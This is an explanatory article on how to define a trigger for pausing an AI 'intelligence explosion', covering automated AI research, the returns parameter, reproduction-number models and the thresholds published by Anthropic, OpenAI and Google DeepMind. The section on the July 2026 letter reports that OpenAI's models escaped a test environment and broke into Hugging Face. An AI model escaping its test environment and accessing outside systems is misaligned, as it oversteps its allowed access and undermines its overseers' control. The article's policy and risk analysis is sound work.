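# Defining the trigger point for pausing an intelligence explosion

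## What a pause trigger is and why one is wanted

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvements to AI make further improvement faster and faster. A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, that should start a pause in AI development if it is met. Interest in using such a trigger for an intelligence explosion grew during 2026, as AI systems took over more of the work inside the companies that build them. The aim is to settle what counts as the start of an explosion, and what should happen then, before anyone has to decide in a hurry. But there is no agreed definition of an explosion, and most of the evidence that one had begun would be inside private companies.

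### How AI systems help to build AI systems

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, starts as a large neural network that can do nothing useful. In pretraining, developers feed it a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a check marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

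Before they commit that much computing time, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which data, settings and algorithms are worth using. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes painstaking work in which people adjust settings, run thousands of tests, compare outputs and look for ways to get more out of the same hardware.

AI now does a good deal of this. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take both figures from the company's own reports. They also list failures: GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship, cannot finish some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. The nonprofit METR spent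 eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People there still direct the research and use the models mostly as assistants, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A feedback loop forms when models that do AI research help produce better models, which then do the research better. Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce could do the work of about twenty million researchers, or between two million and two hundred million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model generates about 5 × 10⁵ tokens when working on a task that would take a researcher a day. Frontier companies employ a few thousand researchers.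 The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's models.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers define the term differently. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) applies it to AI that takes over meaningful parts of building its successors. The Indian Express reserves it for AI that does all of that work without human intervention. Anthropic may already have AI that meets the first definition, but it plainly has none that meets the second.

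### Good's argument and three kinds of explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

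Good's argument does not establish how long each machine would take to design a better one, and each step might be harder than the one before. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how fast the research workforce grows relative to the difficulty of the research. Good also began with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the present worry begins earlier, with systems that are good at AI research but may be mediocre at other tasks.

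Davidson and colleagues distinguish explosions by what AI has to improve:

- In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, and this alone is enough for rapid, accelerating progress. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months.
- In a chip-technology explosion (their own name is "AI-technology"), better software does not suffice and AI must also design better chips. Manufacturers then need many months to bring the designs into their factories and produce a stock of chips.
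- In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots must also build more chip factories, which takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to come first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% for the full stack. A trigger for the software case would mainly have to bind the owners of AI chips and algorithms, who they think are mostly in the United States. A full-stack explosion would be more likely to involve countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. The software case is also the hardest to detect in time, because its feedback loop is the fastest and companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them.

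### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose a law contained the following clause, which is invented and whose numbers carry no authority:

*If the best models of any developer, released or unreleased, improve over six months at more than three times their average rate in 2022–2024 on a named benchmark index, and an accredited outside auditor finds this in two successive monthly readings, the head of the national AI agency shall declare it within seven days, and all registered developers shall stop training new models for ninety days.*

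Such a clause has six parts, and a drafter has to choose each of them.

- The quantity measured is the rate at which benchmark scores improve. Other quantities can give very different answers. Anthropic's staff rated themselves about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model, while its models' scores grew at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, as The Indian Express reported from METR's findings. A threshold of three would have fired on the staff's productivity and stayed silent on the scores.
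- The baseline is the average rate in 2022–2024. "Three times" means nothing without one, and a drafter who picks a faster period as the baseline makes the trigger harder to reach.
- The threshold is three times the baseline, over six months.
- The evidence accepted is two successive readings by an auditor who can see unreleased models. That access matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have denied a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models removed that reading. Anthropic in turn redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result for themselves.
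- The person who decides is the head of the agency. The auditor supplies a number and has no power to stop anything.
- The action that follows is a ninety-day halt to training. A milder clause might stop only certain automated research, or cap how fast capabilities may grow.

This example is a rate-based trigger because it compares the current pace of progress with an earlier pace. The ratio of the two is the speed-up. A level-based trigger would fire when AI reached a specified capability or did a specified share of the research, regardless of how quickly it got there.

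### Why fix the condition beforehand

A company that judges whether it has reached its own limit has a large financial stake in the answer. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. She notes that OpenAI accounted for this pressure in its own rules in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

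People can still dispute whether a written condition has been met if its wording is loose. A numerical threshold and a named judge would have left less room for dispute in Anthropic's case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the company's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" as already crossed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own account within weeks, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

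Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Publishing the trigger condition limits the officials who apply it as well as the companies that must obey it.

An explosion would also move faster than ordinary policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want preparations in place before it starts. In one of their calculations, progress reaches ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, so advances that now take a year would take about five weeks. At that pace, AI would advance as much during three months of argument over whether an explosion had begun as it now does in two and a half years.

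Company staff most often argue for a trigger by pointing to their rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the leading companies increasingly agree a slowdown may become necessary, but that none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. With a shared trigger, no company has to go first, because all of them must stop on the same day, based on the same measurement. This works only if each company can check that the others have stopped, and experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules for that reason.

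The idea of tying a pause to a test result is older than the present debate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, based pauses on dangerous-capability evaluations, which previous calls for a moratorium had not done. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such broad agreement is easy to get while "sufficiently" is undefined, but a trigger has to replace that word with something measurable.

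### Doubts about the explosion, and about waiting for it

Many informed people expect no intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs cause unavoidable delays. They judge the evidence mixed and in places indirect, but on balance compatible with an explosion.

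In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith summarised the sceptics' case on his blog, Noahpinion. Ramez Naam holds that AI automates only short stretches of the research process, that further gains will need exponentially more computing power and money, and that no acceleration has yet shown up. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models advanced very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence against Naam's claim that no acceleration has shown up, although it relies on the company's internal capability index and on data that are not public.

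None of this makes a trigger pointless. People who expect no explosion can accept a condition they expect never to be met. Their risk is a false alarm, so they have good reason to care what evidence counts as meeting it.

Smith has two deeper objections. First, he argues that halving the pace of progress would only move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he does not believe anyone could engineer a complete halt. This is a serious argument against slowing down as a cure. It is weaker against a pause meant to gain a few years for security and oversight, unless one shares his view that research on controlling AI would immediately fall behind anyway. Second, he doubts that an explosion would be distinguishable from the rapid progress already under way. This objection is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a trigger, because a condition that cannot distinguish the two will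 fire too early or not at all.

Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, worries about waiting, as he expects much faster gains within a year or two. In his Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed to slow it later are in place. On this view, a trigger is of little use without the means to act on it.

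### The letter of July and the paper of September 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A copy of the list saved on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among the signers.

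The letter's signatories want the US government to support international cooperation on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not specify a trigger. OpenAI came closest to specifying one when it endorsed the letter. It said acceleration may at some point be "so high that the world will need to pace" AI's advance, but did not say how high.

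Mowshowitz, who printed the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter was deliberately vague and that this was the right choice, because it let people sign without agreeing on when to act or how serious the danger is. thezvi also reproduces criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the letter too soft. He considers it misleading to talk about buying time for security measures that would be useless once self-improvement starts in earnest.

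The September paper by Chan and colleagues is far more detailed. Its 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, urge policymakers to monitor the automation of AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Those from the companies signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

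They already supply several parts of a trigger. They suggest measuring the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. The evidence would come from standardised reports and independent auditors, possibly stationed inside the companies. The proposed actions include pausing specific research workloads and limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Such a limit is most of a rate-based trigger, but they do not give a number for it. They also supply no baseline or threshold, and they do not say who would declare an explosion under way. Their definition, a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less", is too vague to test against data. They concede in a note that making it precise is "tricky" and leave that to future work. Davidson and colleagues had also declined to set a threshold in 2025, because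 any exact speed would be "fairly arbitrary".

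## Choosing the event the trigger should detect

The "dramatic acceleration" that Chan and colleagues describe could be any of three events. AI might give human researchers a one-off boost, after which they continue at the new, faster pace. It might take over research completely. Or progress might become self-sustaining, so that it would keep accelerating even if nobody added another researcher or chip. Only self-sustaining progress matches the runaway process that Good had in mind, and it is also the hardest to observe.

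### Three events that share a name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for all of them. The term also has a third meaning, besides the loose and strict ones given earlier. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR stopped using the term for technical purposes because of this confusion.

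Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define the events separately in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI research is automatable once AI can improve the technology at least as well as human researchers can, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. No measurement could confirm that, so a trigger cannot use this definition.

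Many accounts put the events in a fixed sequence in which AI helps, then takes over, and then progress runs away. Other sequences are possible:

- Full automation may come without self-sustaining progress. If research gets harder faster than AI researchers improve, automation produces a burst of progress that fades.
- Self-sustaining progress may come before full automation. People can remain part of the loop if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, as Burtsev argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).
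- Acceleration may come mostly through money. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. In principle this loop could sustain itself even if AI did little of the research.
- The boost may be all that happens. *Lossy self-improvement* makes this case: *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and computing power will bring more and more waste and repetition.

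### The returns parameter

Whether automated research speeds up or fades depends mainly on one number, the returns parameter r. Tom Davidson, quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, defines r as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the quality of AI software and E is the cumulative effort put into improving it, S is proportional to E to the power r.

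The condition for self-sustaining progress follows in three steps.

1. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per day. After each doubling, effort then accumulates twice as fast.
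3. The time a doubling takes is the effort it needs divided by the speed at which effort accumulates. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last but takes 0.89 times as long, so the tenth doubling takes about a third as long as the first. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so the tenth takes about fourteen times as long as the first. At exactly r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.

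This arithmetic weakens a common argument against an explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports Garicano and Imas's finding that every unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. But each doubling also requires more effort than the last when r is 1.2. The rising effort prevents self-sustaining progress only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the one before.

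The derivation assumes that r stays constant and that only research effort limits progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that scarce chips and long training runs would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds exist because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

### Estimates of r

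Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both have grown steadily, the ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Forethought starts from estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every 3.6 months. It chooses a halving time of six months, compares this with growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. But the eight-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months, and that uncertainty alone could change r by a factor of nearly three.

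Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that researchers use for experiments. They take both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the boundary. Other estimates they cite put the yearly gain in efficiency at 2.5 times for pretraining at the largest scale, and at 3.5 or 10 times for the whole process of building a model. If effort still tripled each year, r would be about 0.8, 1.1 or 2.1, respectively.

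Effort may now be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r unless efficiency had also grown faster. The evidence therefore fits either answer, consistent with the even odds Davidson and colleagues gave for a software explosion.

### How strong the loop is today

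The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Until then, software twice as good does not double the research effort, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other quantities, which measure how much a model's capabilities rise as algorithms improve and how much research effort rises as models become more capable. Progress sustains itself if the product of all three exceeds 1.

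They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. From past models, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The estimated actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

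This result could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not raise research output by the same factor, because experiments also need chips. Both points suggest the loop is weaker than 60%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If productivity doubled over only the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also falls to about 7% if r is 2.1 instead of 1, and the 9% average already exceeds that. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

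Naam thinks the loop is much further from that point and would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He assumes that greater autonomy alone does not remove diminishing returns. In his classification, AI may improve itself with increasing autonomy and still need a conceptual breakthrough before that improvement can run away. He also relies on OpenAI's records of real research tasks, in which models reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about fifteen minutes.

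Cunningham and colleagues' figures, by contrast, imply that the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Their strongest reply to a large estimate such as Naam's is that the loop's strength changes, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Patel's comparison with mathematics supports this reply. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so. His estimate is a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a drafter should not treat it as a safety margin.

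### The reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar condition by treating AI development as a system that either amplifies small improvements or damps them. He defines a recursive reproduction number, which works like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, approval and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when R is below 1, the effect dies away.

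In Burtsev's basic model, R does not depend on the size of the research budget, because doubling the staff and chips speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. A company can therefore progress very fast with R below 1 by spending more.

R can also pass 1 without any visible change. Just above the threshold, amplification is slow, and the time needed to build each new model limits it further. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.1 and a development cycle lasts six months, the effect of an extra improvement would take more than three and a half years to double, however much computing power the company added. A benchmark curve would look like ordinary progress for much of that time.

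A trigger also can't rely on measuring each company separately, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and 0.5 from the other's advances. Each is below 1 by itself, but together they have a value of 1.1 and amplify each other's improvements.

Amplification can also end. In Burtsev's model, R falls below 1 as a research approach nears its limits, unless a breakthrough opens new research directions. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" caused by uneven AI abilities. If two processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one, even cutting that one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

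### Growth without a vertical asymptote

Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 implies that software quality reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about four and a half years, and the growth curve has a vertical asymptote at that point. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous.

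Real feedback takes time because a company must design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit into four years, but generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period.

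Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI shortened the loop, become exponential at a much higher rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, a capability measure could rise 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on.

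These results show that evidence from a limited period cannot prove or rule out an asymptote, because the outcome depends on what happens later. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers even with no further acceleration. Companies can measure generation time, and he suggests requiring them to report it for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

He also shows that the choice of scale can decide whether growth looks faster than exponential. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The same problem arises with the ECI, because Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of the score rather than the score itself. A clause about "accelerating" progress therefore has to specify the scale used to measure it.

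### Why a doubled pace does not settle the matter

Anthropic said that its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse concluded in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that, if the figure was right, the company had "largely met its own definition" of recursive self-improvement. METR later measured a similar speed-up at Anthropic. A twofold speed-up is evidence of a boost, but it does not show that r exceeds 1, because r determines how the pace changes from one doubling to the next.

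Suppose software quality had been doubling every six months, and full automation cut the next doubling to three. The model above then gives these times in months, with the stock of chips fixed:

| Doubling after automation | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

All three columns begin with the same twofold speed-up. With r = 0.7, progress is slower by the fourth doubling than it was before automation. The cases differ by the second doubling, but researchers cannot measure doubling times accurately enough to tell 2.7 months from 4.0. In practice, companies also keep adding staff and chips, which can hide a weakening feedback loop or make ordinary expansion look like feedback.

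More data might not end the dispute. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, drew this conclusion from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Participants kept talking past each other because they had different models of research in mind:

- In the explosion model, AI automates a growing share of the work, each gain helps to remove the next bottleneck, and the boost grows from 20% to tenfold and beyond.
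- In the fizzle model, AI also automates more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding.
- In the Amdahl's law model, named after a rule about computer performance, the tasks AI cannot do limit the whole process. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, progress would double and then accelerate no further.
- In the expanding-pie model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

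A doubled pace is compatible with all of them. Toner and colleagues found that both optimists and sceptics about rapid progress could explain away unwelcome evidence. If a model cannot operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software tools around it and predict a quick recovery. If AI automates many more tasks, a sceptic can reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress is now closer to its next obstacle.

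This warning against expecting one decisive measurement is sound, but evidence can still count against a view. A sustained speed-up, for example, would refute the prediction that AI would not accelerate research at all. Toner and colleagues themselves want companies to disclose more, including whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work. Burtsev would look at the strength of feedback and the growing difficulty of research over several successive development cycles, which takes longer than measuring the pace once.

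A trigger that requires proof that progress has become self-sustaining would probably fire too late and could miss dangerous cases altogether. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which full automation with r = 0.7 still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year without any additional chips. Regulators would have much the same reason to act that year whether or not the feedback loop later faded. A safer trigger would detect a boost of a stated size or a stated degree of automation, with estimates of r used to decide how cautiously to set it. Such a trigger will sometimes stop progress that would have slowed anyway.

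## Choosing between capability levels and rates of progress

A pause point defined as a given degree of automation calls for a trigger based on capability level, while one defined as a given speedup in research calls for a trigger based on the rate of progress. One trigger can be met without the other. AI may become able to do all of a laboratory's research without doubling the pace of progress, or it may double the pace while people still do part of the work.

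### One laboratory, two outcomes

In a hypothetical laboratory, each research project takes ten weeks. The staff spend one week choosing a question and interpreting the results, and two weeks writing code. The experiments run on the laboratory's chips for the other seven weeks. The laboratory always runs the same number of projects at once, and its progress depends only on how many it finishes. The level-based trigger fires when AI can do all the staff's work at a similar cost. The rate-based trigger fires when progress reaches twice its pace before AI.

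In the automation case, AI matches the staff at every task and works so fast that their three weeks of work take almost no time, but the experiments still take seven weeks. In the acceleration case, AI is a superb programmer with poor judgement, so people still need their week for questions and results. But the AI writes the code in almost no time, and the code is so efficient that the experiments take only three weeks.

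| Weeks per project | Before AI | Automation case | Acceleration case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions, interpreting results | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Speed-up | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Only the level-based trigger fires in the automation case, and only the rate-based trigger fires in the acceleration case.

Whether the alarm in the automation case is false depends on what the trigger is for. If it is meant to catch fast progress, the alarm is premature but still useful, because progress would reach 3.3 times the old pace as soon as someone cut the experiments to three weeks. If it is meant to catch AI building its successors without people understanding the work, the alarm is right at any speed. The level-based trigger's failure in the acceleration case is harder to justify, because the laboratory makes two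 and a half years of progress in one year and the trigger never fires.

### The levels that companies chose

Three leading developers have published thresholds of both kinds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and OpenAI was still using the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April.

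| Company | Level | Rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Overall capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate, with conditions on the cause and on further acceleration | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review |
| OpenAI | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
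| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Use of AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Tighter security, and safeguards before external or high-risk internal use |

Each company treats either condition as enough to trigger a response, although Google DeepMind attaches a different security level to each. Only OpenAI responds by halting development. Google DeepMind does not require its deployment safeguards to be in place before development continues, and Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

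Small differences in wording change the levels a lot. "Any team" in Google DeepMind's definition could mean every team or just one, and AI might automate one narrow team years before it could automate them all. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by naming its entire research staff. Its test is also hypothetical, because its models could meet it without the company dismissing anyone. OpenAI's phrase doesn't settle whether the automation case counts, because AI in that case is faster than the staff but no better at research.

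*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower level that is easier to estimate. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It counts most research and engineering as automated once a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. To tell when a laboratory is getting close to that level, it suggests tracking how much code AI writes, whether AI can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find it.

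The imagined laboratory passes this test in both cases. In the acceleration case, giving up AI would cut the pace from 2.5 to 1, a 60% reduction. With half the staff, the week of human work would take two weeks, so projects would take five weeks instead of four and the pace would fall by 20%. In the automation case, giving up AI would slow the pace by 30%, and halving the staff would not slow it at all. A level set below full automation can therefore detect an acceleration that a test of complete replacement misses. It will also trigger earlier than that test, and more often when nothing dramatic follows.

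### The rates that companies chose

Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) grows ninefold. A doubled rate would therefore raise effective compute roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

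Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as doubling the rate of progress. The February 2026 version of the policy could be read as saying that it does, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. The distinction matters in the automation case, where researchers' own tasks take almost no time but progress rises by only 40%.

The current version sets three further conditions:

- The new rate must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
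- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or general productivity.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July to clarify how it applies when research gets harder. Suppose research had become so much harder that a laboratory without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because the trend might continue, with AI's growing help offsetting the growing difficulty. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

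The condition on further acceleration also excludes cases in which AI has already sped up progress but is not expected to speed it up more. In the acceleration case, AI has clearly raised progress to 2.5 times the baseline. If AI could not shorten the four weeks that remain, nobody would expect further acceleration, so Anthropic's rate condition would not be met. Its level condition would not be met either, because AI could not replace the staff. The laboratory could run at 2.5 times its old pace indefinitely without meeting the threshold.

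Anthropic's rate condition, however, can be met early, because the company may "observe or expect" the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that forecasts matter because, by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research that produced it is already over. A rate-based trigger that accepts forecasts can fire as early as a level-based one, but it is only as reliable as the forecasts.

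Google DeepMind's acceleration level is reached only after AI has already sped up progress. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially" and no period for the "historical rates". It allows the company's own progress as evidence because it thinks no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. It recommends less security for acceleration than for full automation because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a stolen model would be worth less on its own.

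Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold that combines a capability level with a rate of progress. AI would cross it when AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities (within about a year, for example), meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. The threshold is a capability level, but the capability is fast improvement, so AI could cross it before a speed-up appeared in any data.

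This threshold would make a poor legal trigger. Clymer and colleagues list things to watch, including the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. They propose no specific metric, because developers may notice when improvement stalls but cannot be confident that a gradual rise will last beyond a year. They call both their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

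### Pausing at 2x because 3x may be dangerous

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, March 2025), Tom Davidson proposed a trigger for a pause. He considers AI very dangerous once it could make a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halved every twelve months in that period, it would then halve every four.

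He gives three reasons for choosing 3x. First, AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to speed up progress that much. Second, three halvings a year would bring an eightfold gain from better training algorithms alone. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system. Third, once progress reaches 3x, it may soon become much faster.

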